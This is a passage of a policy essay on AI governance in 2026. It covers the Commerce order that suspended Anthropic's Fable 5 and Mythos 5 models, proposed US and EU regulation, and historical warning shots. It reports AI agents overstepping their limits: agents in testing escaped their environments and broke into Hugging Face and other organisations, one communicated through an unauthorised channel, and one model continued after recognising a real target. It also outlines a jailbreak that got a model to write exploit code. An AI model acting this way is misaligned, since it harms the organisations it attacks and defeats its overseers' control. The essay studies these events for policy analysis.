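On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. A week earlier President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to show the government such models before release. Several people told reporters that officials had described Anthropic's release as the order's first test, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

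Researchers at Amazon soon found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

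On Friday 12 June officials telephoned Anthropic. The two sides disagree about what happened next. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the officials gave no details and asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes. A senior official said that Anthropic didn't take the problem seriously and claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat. The company's side denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

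At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the US. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

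On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the list named more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the order altogether on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

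Lutnick also got more lasting commitments from Anthropic. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that he justified withdrawing the controls by citing the company's promises to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on releasing future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises.

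### A power built for another purpose

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain sales. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chipmakers from supplying particular Chinese customers (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). As far as anyone knows, it had never sent one about a particular frontier model (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

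The letter cited two powers. One lets Commerce require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The other lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the model's hacking ability gave the government a real reason to worry about foreign spies. But it knows of no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on that basis, regardless of nationality or occupation.

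It is also doubtful that letting people abroad use Fable counts as an export. They send questions over the internet and get answers, while the model stays on its servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it.

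The government's best reply is probably to point to *distillation*, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Fable's answers could carry some of its abilities to China this way. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the US expressly excludes that version.

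Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left the company little to ask a court for. A legally doubtful power can survive for a long time if the government ends each dispute before a judge rules on it.

People who want firm action on AI have as much reason to dislike this as the companies do. If Anthropic had ignored the letter and won in court, the government would have had nothing to use against the next model, which might be far more dangerous. Just Security partly excuses Commerce because, without broader safety rules, the department may have had no option but a private, one-off directive.

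### What the government knew, and whether the order fitted it

Anthropic's first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), said the government had given the company only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and the flaws Fable found were minor and already known. Officials gave Fox Business a much more alarming account, saying that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

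Anthropic's version is easier to test. Anthropic gave the same task to other models and reported that several weaker ones found the same flaws. All eight it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also write the same code for exploiting one of the flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and on 12 June it had not mentioned the exploit code. But the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could have repeated the comparison before Lutnick signed anything. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

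If Anthropic is right, the order's harms outweighed its benefits however serious the danger from AI hackers is, because removing one of nine models that can do the same thing barely reduces the risk.

The order was also wider than the threat in some ways and narrower in others. The worry was that criminals or hostile states would misuse Fable, but the letter did not forbid American criminals to use it. In practice, it removed the model from everybody, including people who used it to protect their networks. Baran reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected. A company whose sales software sent requests to Fable in the background would also have had to find that connection and work out which employees were foreign.

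The order still had some justification. On 12 June officials couldn't be sure that the jailbreak was a narrow one. If it had worked for every kind of hacking task, anyone with an account might have had the abilities that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous for general release. Switching off a three-day-old product for a weekend while experts compared their findings would do little harm and would guard against that risk. But this justifies only an order lasting a few days, with the evidence shared from the start, and this one lasted 18 days.

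The procedure did little to correct mistakes. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review because "is informed" letters don't need one (S&P Global, 2026). An ordinary export licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Asked whether the order had followed a call from Amazon, Kessler said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, which he attributed to CAISI.

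In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade the department to lift the order, and who would decide. A company facing a product recall would normally expect these answers at the start, but Anthropic had to get them by negotiating.

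### Was it a punishment?

Many people saw the order as revenge. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wanted to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, as saying he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the model had not frightened officials very much. Others thought Anthropic alone was to blame, because it had advertised its model as a kind of weapon.

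The government's treatment of OpenAI is evidence that the order against Anthropic wasn't simply revenge. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June only for a small group of partners, and in early July the government allowed a general release. So officials also held back a model from a company they had no such quarrel with. OpenAI did as they asked, but Anthropic, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The order may have punished that refusal more than the old quarrel. Still, a company on better terms with the White House might have got more than 90 minutes. Nobody outside the government can rule this out, because Lutnick didn't give his reasons.

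### Voluntary review and an unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June, relies on voluntary cooperation. The order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help select those partners.

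The order covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at it but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify for review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme will have gaps if developers do not take part or if 30 days is too short to find the problems.

Trump's order expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", yet ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, calls this a stark contradiction. Legally it isn't quite one, because the clause applies only to its own section of the order and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. In practice, though, Conner has a good case. When a congressman asked how the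 government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't.

Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews by the deadline at the start of August, but the White House wouldn't publish it. The hacking test is classified, which makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on it. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the executive order didn't classify the framework. There is no obvious security reason to hide who reviews a model or how a company can object.

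Outsiders know about the framework from people who were briefed on it. Curi and Caputo reported that it applies to closed models, whose developers don't release the files, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither term. Various officials, rather than one office, carry out the reviews. Companies at the August meeting could not photograph the document, so they have been working from memory. Semafor reported that firms that weren't invited may stay out because they don't know what they would be joining. According to Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the most important technology in the world can't have "secret, voluntary rules".

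Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to fix. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Curi and Caputo learned that the framework had no process for publicly reporting such incidents. Dozens of outside experts would probably have spotted this in a published draft. The framework was still secret in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had gone to court to obtain it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

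A voluntary scheme also cannot block a release. If the reviewers think on the thirtieth day that a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the framework gives them no way to stop it. They would have to persuade the company or threaten it with another export letter. Neither would do much about open models, which anyone can download and keep. The framework excludes these models, which include most of the best Chinese ones. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them.

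"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened to Fable and GPT-5.6, but it makes the system sound slightly better than it is. An applicant for a real licence knows what standard to meet and can appeal a refusal. American AI developers in late 2026 face most of the disadvantages of licensing without these protections, and the public has no assurance that a regulator has examined every dangerous model.

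### The European rules

The EU's AI Act gives regulators a purpose-built power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold. The developer must also test the model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

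The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these aren't enough, test the model itself. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer sees the Commission's preliminary findings and can answer them before it has to pay, and it can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

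Under such rules Anthropic would have known the case against it, and the Commission would have had to put its reasons on record. But requests, tests and replies might easily have taken months, whereas Lutnick acted three days after the release. The Commission also has no general power to approve a model before release, so a developer that thinks it has met its duties can release the model and argue its case afterwards. Enforcement had been under way for only four months by December 2026, so there is very little evidence of whether the Commission would withdraw a popular American model.

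In June, an order from Washington cut off Europeans' access to Fable. That was awkward for the administration, which was promoting exports of American AI. One industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* thought foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American models. The White House defended the order as balancing innovation and security.

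### The bills in Congress

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic asked Congress for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposal covered large companies' models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations and addressed four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which he soon needed.

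The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The text that the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) published in July covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of an earlier draft, private verifiers licensed by the government would monitor the most powerful models and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

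The bill would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, such as California's SB 53. It would override a narrower set of state laws than the June draft that preceded it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but still worse than nothing because it would have overridden so many state laws.

In October Politico published another draft bill, which Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing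 more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). The government would have to show this to a court.

Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. That is partly a point in the draft's favour, because the government can currently stop a model without giving a reason. The draft would almost certainly have prevented the June order, because nobody has suggested that Amazon's jailbreak was about to cause a billion dollars of damage.

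The word "imminent" is a more serious problem. It is the test for pre-emptive force, which does far more harm than holding back a product. Most warnings about loss of control concern dangers that build up over months or years, and by the time a judge could call one imminent, it might be too late to block anything. The grounds that Bot Mutiny reports for blocking a model don't include AI that speeds up AI research, the fourth danger on Anthropic's June list.

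Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft translated the June proposal into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company admitted that the part overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

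The FRONTIER Act was still a bill at that point, and it had a rival in the Senate that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were preparing. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites people who said in September that the rival was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in the states, modest bills that resemble what companies already do have become law, while stricter ones have failed.

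### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order (Fable and Mythos) | A minister | Whatever persuades the minister | Hours | Negotiation, or a lawsuit afterwards | Fines, and prison for wilful breaches |
| Licence (nuclear reactors) | A specialist regulator | The applicant's, judged by published standards | Months or years | A hearing, then the courts | No operation without it |
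| Regulator's withdrawal order (EU AI Act) | The European Commission | The company's documents and the Commission's own tests | Probably weeks or months | A reply before any fine, then the EU's court | Up to 3% of turnover |
| Court order (FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft) | A judge | Both sides' | Days if urgent, otherwise months | A higher court | Contempt of court |
| Duty to report (California's SB 53) | Nobody has to decide | The company's own account | 15 days for most incidents | Little to appeal against | Up to $1 million per violation |

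These routes place the burden of proof differently. A licence requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough before release, while a court order requires the government to show that the model is dangerous. The June order took effect before either side had to show anything. Because the developer carries the burden, a licence is the strongest protection if regulators know what a safe model looks like. If they don't, they will either refuse almost everything or approve whatever the company's own tests support. The disputes over Anthropic's risk reports suggest that nobody yet has a standard good enough to base a licence on.

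Courts can act quickly, although speed is the usual argument for leaving the decision to a minister. An American federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day, even without hearing the other side. Such an order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it, so the government has to come back with evidence. The June order lasted more than 14 days without any judge seeing the case.

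Aviation has a version that keeps the first decision with experts. In an emergency, the FAA can suspend an airline's certificate at once. The airline then has two days to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. A similar rule for AI would have let Lutnick switch off Fable on the Friday but made him defend the decision about a week later, when he could have been asked why GPT-5.5 was still running. Conner wants Congress to attach similar protections to any such power, namely disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

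Such a rule would still apply mainly to products. The 30-day review, the export letter and the European power of withdrawal all concern models that a company offers to others or is about to offer. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were ones OpenAI was still testing. If the worst danger comes from models that a company uses to build their successors, blocking a release may come months too late. Of the measures in the table, only SB 53 already makes companies report regularly on the risks of models they use internally. An emergency power over AI would also have to let the government stop a test or a training run. The evidence for doing so would be harder to check, because outside researchers can't try the model themselves.

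## Getting a costly decision through domestic politics

Even a well-designed emergency power over AI needs a majority vote, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of the bills that would create one. The companies such a law would restrain know it would affect them and roughly what they would lose, but the people it would protect don't know whether they need protection.

### Kingdon's three streams

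Between 1976 and 1979 John Kingdon, an American political scientist, held 247 interviews about health and transport policy with people in and around the federal government. He wanted to know why officials took some ideas seriously and ignored others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he concluded that three things must coincide. Officials must see a problem they should deal with, somebody must already have a proposal that looks workable and affordable, and the political moment must be right, perhaps because of an election or a change in the public mood. Kingdon called these "streams" because each develops mostly independently. When they meet, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and people who have pushed their proposal for years try to get it adopted.

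American drug law is a good example. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, but his bill was making little progress. In July 1962 Americans learned that a sedative called thalidomide had caused thousands of babies abroad to be born with malformed limbs, and that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept it off the American market. In October Congress passed Kefauver's bill with no votes against. Its main new rule required companies to prove that their drugs worked. But thalidomide was unsafe, and the agency could already refuse unsafe drugs. Congress had passed the proposal that was ready, even though it didn't quite address the problem behind the scandal.

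Kingdon's account predicts that a shock won't produce a law by itself, that the chance to act will be brief, and that any law that passes will be based on a proposal written before the shock. The last prediction is the easiest to test, because the dates of drafts can be compared with the date of the shock.

The rest of the theory is hard to refute. A historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable moment if a law passes, and blame the moment if it fails. Defenders of the theory can also explain away apparent counterexamples. In March 2020 many governments ordered whole populations to stay at home, which hardly any pandemic plan had suggested, but a defender can reply that the Chinese lockdown of Wuhan in January had supplied the proposal. Michael Jones and colleagues reviewed 311 applications of the theory in *A River Runs Through It* (2016) and found that researchers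 defined its main concepts inconsistently. The theory is probably best used as a list of things to check before an event, when nobody can yet fit the answers to the outcome.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Many people who worry about AI believe governments will act only after a warning shot. The two best-known nuclear accidents suggest this is partly right.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but officials contradicted each other and about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. President Carter appointed a commission, and the nuclear regulator tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans. The industry also set up its own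 body to inspect plants and compare their performance. The regulator did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012, although utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

No treaty followed. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but the accident had harmed nobody abroad and had exposed faults that the US could fix alone.

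A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Moscow admitted to an accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later. By 26 September, governments had adopted two conventions through the IAEA. One requires states to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets terms for emergency help. The IAEA could move this fast partly because it had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which fits Kingdon's argument that crises create openings for proposals already prepared.

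However, the conventions required very little. Neither made any reactor safer. Governments did not agree on a treaty about safety itself until 1994, and that one relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, without penalties. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000. So the most impressive case of a warning shot producing a treaty produced a reporting duty, which is near the bottom of the ladder of coercive measures.

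Both accidents also followed less dramatic warnings. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators made a mistake. The same kind of valve later stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators made the same mistake. An engineer at the manufacturer had urged it to warn other plants, but it had not done so by then. In 1983, tests on a Soviet reactor in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods could briefly *raise* the power, a flaw that later helped destroy the Chernobyl reactor. These warnings were very informative to anyone who understood them, but they frightened no one outside the industry.

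### Five conditions for a treaty

Writers on AI governance have concluded from cases like these that a shock is more likely to produce an international agreement if a suitable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main states' interests are aligned, and a remedy is available. Adding the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan and the COVID-19 pandemic gives four cases for checking these conditions.

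| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned interests | Remedy available | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | IAEA | Yes | No | Little reason to negotiate | Yes, at home | None |
| Chernobyl | IAEA | Yes | Severe | Yes, on early warning | Yes, published guidelines | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima | IAEA | Yes | Slight | Partly | Partly | A non-binding action plan |
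| COVID-19 | World Health Organization | Disputed | Severe | No, states competed for vaccines | Partly | A treaty in 2025, without the US |

Of the five conditions, harm across borders has the most support, because it distinguishes Chernobyl from the other two nuclear accidents. An existing institution was present in all four cases, so it can't explain why the results differed, though the 1986 conventions would surely have taken longer without one. Explaining agreement by "aligned interests" is close to saying that states agree when they want to agree. With only four cases, the five conditions can be made to fit almost any pattern of results.

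The conditions also concern agreements between states, and a single government can act without most of them. In the autumn of 2010, Angela Merkel's coalition extended the working lives of Germany's nuclear plants. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, she ordered the oldest ones shut, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. German reactors had not become more dangerous, but an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, most voters disliked nuclear power, and an important state election was two weeks away when she ordered the shutdowns.

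A warning shot can make a government act without improving its judgment. Germany's phase-out of nuclear power after Fukushima was a costly, binding decision, and perhaps a bad one. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that air pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power killed about 1,100 people a year.

### Acting before a disaster

Governments sometimes act without a warning shot. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had stationed one there, and the US banned most CFC sprays before anyone had observed a loss of ozone. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and California its reporting law in 2025, without an AI disaster. But these measures either cost little or banned something that hardly anybody was doing. It is much harder to find a government that imposed heavy costs on a large, established industry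 before the public had seen any harm.

Some AI safety advocates reply that the comparison with past disasters is misleading. After Chernobyl, survivors could draw lessons and write conventions, but nobody could do so if the first serious AI accident killed everyone. People survived every disaster in the historical record, so the record can't show how often a warning shot comes before a catastrophe that kills everyone. This is a good reason for governments not to wait for a disaster before acting, but it isn't evidence that they will act sooner.

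The same advocates also argue, more hopefully, that politicians might treat AI as they would a threat of war if they understood that an AI that escaped human control might kill them too. On this argument, politicians could wait for most past disasters because they were unlikely to die in them.

Leaders sometimes act on a danger they have only imagined. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked his top general whether this could really happen, and a week later the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months later Reagan signed the first presidential directive on computer security. Signing it required little sacrifice, however. Nuclear weapons are a harder test, since they threatened leaders personally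 from the start. In 1946 the US and the Soviet Union each proposed to abolish them, but the two sides also feared each other and could not agree on who should give way first. They went on to build tens of thousands of the weapons.

Leaders would also have to believe they are in danger. Most American national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 below 5%, which gives them little reason to fear for their own lives.

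### The break-ins of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had gained access to three other organisations, and on 6 August Meta disclosed a similar case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

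The obvious objection is that people had switched off some of the safeguards. OpenAI says its models ran with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says its models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions, and that these would have blocked the behaviour. Its models had also been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration, and ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that the same outside testing firm, Irregular, was involved in the Anthropic and Meta cases.

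This is a good answer to someone who fears that the chatbot on their phone will do the same tomorrow, but a weaker one to warnings about loss of control. Companies remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so they will keep running their most capable models without them. Nor had anyone at OpenAI asked its models to attack another company. Anthropic can better argue that its incidents were mainly a failure of the test set-up, because its models mostly mistook the targets for part of the exercise. Even so, one older model continued after identifying its target as probably a real system, while the newest one stopped.

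OpenAI's incident, like the nuclear accidents, followed similar events that drew little attention. In late May, an OpenAI team saw one agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and others reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what this meant. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, more than a week after the agents started breaking into Hugging Face.

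The break-ins killed no one and forced no one to leave home, so they were far less frightening than Three Mile Island. A near miss can even reassure people. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people judged a manager whose project had escaped disaster by luck almost as favourably as one whose project had simply succeeded. Someone who already thinks AI is controllable can say that the companies found the problem, fixed it and made it public.

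### What governments did afterwards

Politicians responded quickly, but mostly with proposals and promises.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two members of the House introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody unless it passes |
| September | Governor Newsom orders new AI safety plans | California's agencies, not the companies |
| September | Six companies sign an accord with the White House | Nobody in law |
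| 1 October | Senators Hawley and Murphy have a bill on liability for hacking by AI agents | Nobody unless it passes |
| 15 October | A White House task force adopts its charter | Nobody outside government |
| 19 November | House members found an AI safety caucus | Nobody |
| 3 December | The six companies accept deadlines under the accord | Nobody in law |

The AI Kill Switch Act fits Kingdon's account well because, like Kefauver's bill, it was ready when the scandal came. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, named the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI identified its models as responsible. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful models if the secretary of homeland security ordered it.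 They would also have to report certain serious events, but only those that happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so this bill, like Kefauver's, didn't quite match the scandal.

It is harder to say how much of the rest the break-ins caused. IAPP notes that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was reportedly the main motivation for the bill Senators Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were negotiating. This was one person's statement about the future, but it seems to have moved these senators more than an actual break-in had in July. Perhaps the break-ins had made them more willing to believe him. The House caucus, however, cited the breaches directly. Seven of its 26 founders are Republicans, which Smalley calls notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI (*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*,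 2026).

President Trump's own response was an accord that he called "morally binding" and a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force's leaders warned companies that late notification of incidents "will not be tolerated", and one of its leaders is to build a system for reporting breaches and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. In December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that these promises are still voluntary and have no stated deadline for the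 auditors to finish.

These changes are real, and they came faster than most legislation does. But no federal law followed, and the government is not known to have ordered any company to stop a test or a training run. In June it had taken two Anthropic models off the market over a jailbreak that had harmed nobody, yet it issued no comparable order in July, when models broke into another company. One reason may be that the export power Commerce used in June covers who may have access to a model, and access was not the problem in a company's own test. The government may also have trusted OpenAI more.

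### Wide concern against concentrated costs

Most Americans would like AI to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 8 October 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said it was too fast. Roughly eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

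These answers show what people prefer but not how strongly. In the AP-NORC poll, nearly as many respondents wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control, and most also thought economic growth was highly important, but they did not have to choose among these goals. A politician would learn much more from a question such as "Would you accept slower medical research, or a smaller pension fund, for a slower AI industry?"

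Suppose a rule would cost five companies $2 billion a year and spare 340 million Americans $10 billion a year in expected harm. The benefit to the country would be five times the cost. But each company would lose $400 million a year, enough to justify hiring many lobbyists, while each person would gain only about $29, too little for most people to spend an afternoon writing to Congress. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups with small individual stakes tend to lose to small groups with large ones. Everyone in the large group benefits from the rule whether or not they helped to win it, so most people leave the work to others. Organizing support for a rule on AI is even harder, because nobody will ever know whether the rule saved them.

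A proposal can fail even when a large majority of the public supports it. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a Connecticut school, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for more gun sales. The proposal got 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. There were fewer opponents than supporters, but more of the opponents would choose a candidate on that issue alone.

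AI companies have the means to do the same. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Far more money is available for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had written an AI safety law. Seeing a colleague targeted may be enough to influence other politicians, even if the fund never defeats them in an election.

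However, the industry's money goes to both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Olson's argument is less decisive here, because a split industry can't block a rule as easily as a united one. Something similar happened with CFCs once DuPont preferred an international limit to the alternatives. The companies can also lose when they ask for too much. A proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws raised a simple question, and the governors of both parties and child safety groups who objected were organised too. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from a budget bill.

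The argument that regulation would hand China the lead in AI lets opponents resist it without denying the danger or defending a company's profits, and persuading a few senators or one president can be enough to stop a bill. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about this argument at a hearing on 30 September. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents do, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The public seems less concerned about the rivalry. Slightly fewer than half of the respondents in the AP-NORC poll called competing with China highly important. The argument is also much stronger against a long halt, which might well lose the US its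 lead, than against requiring companies to report break-ins or pay for them, which would hardly slow them down.

### After the November elections

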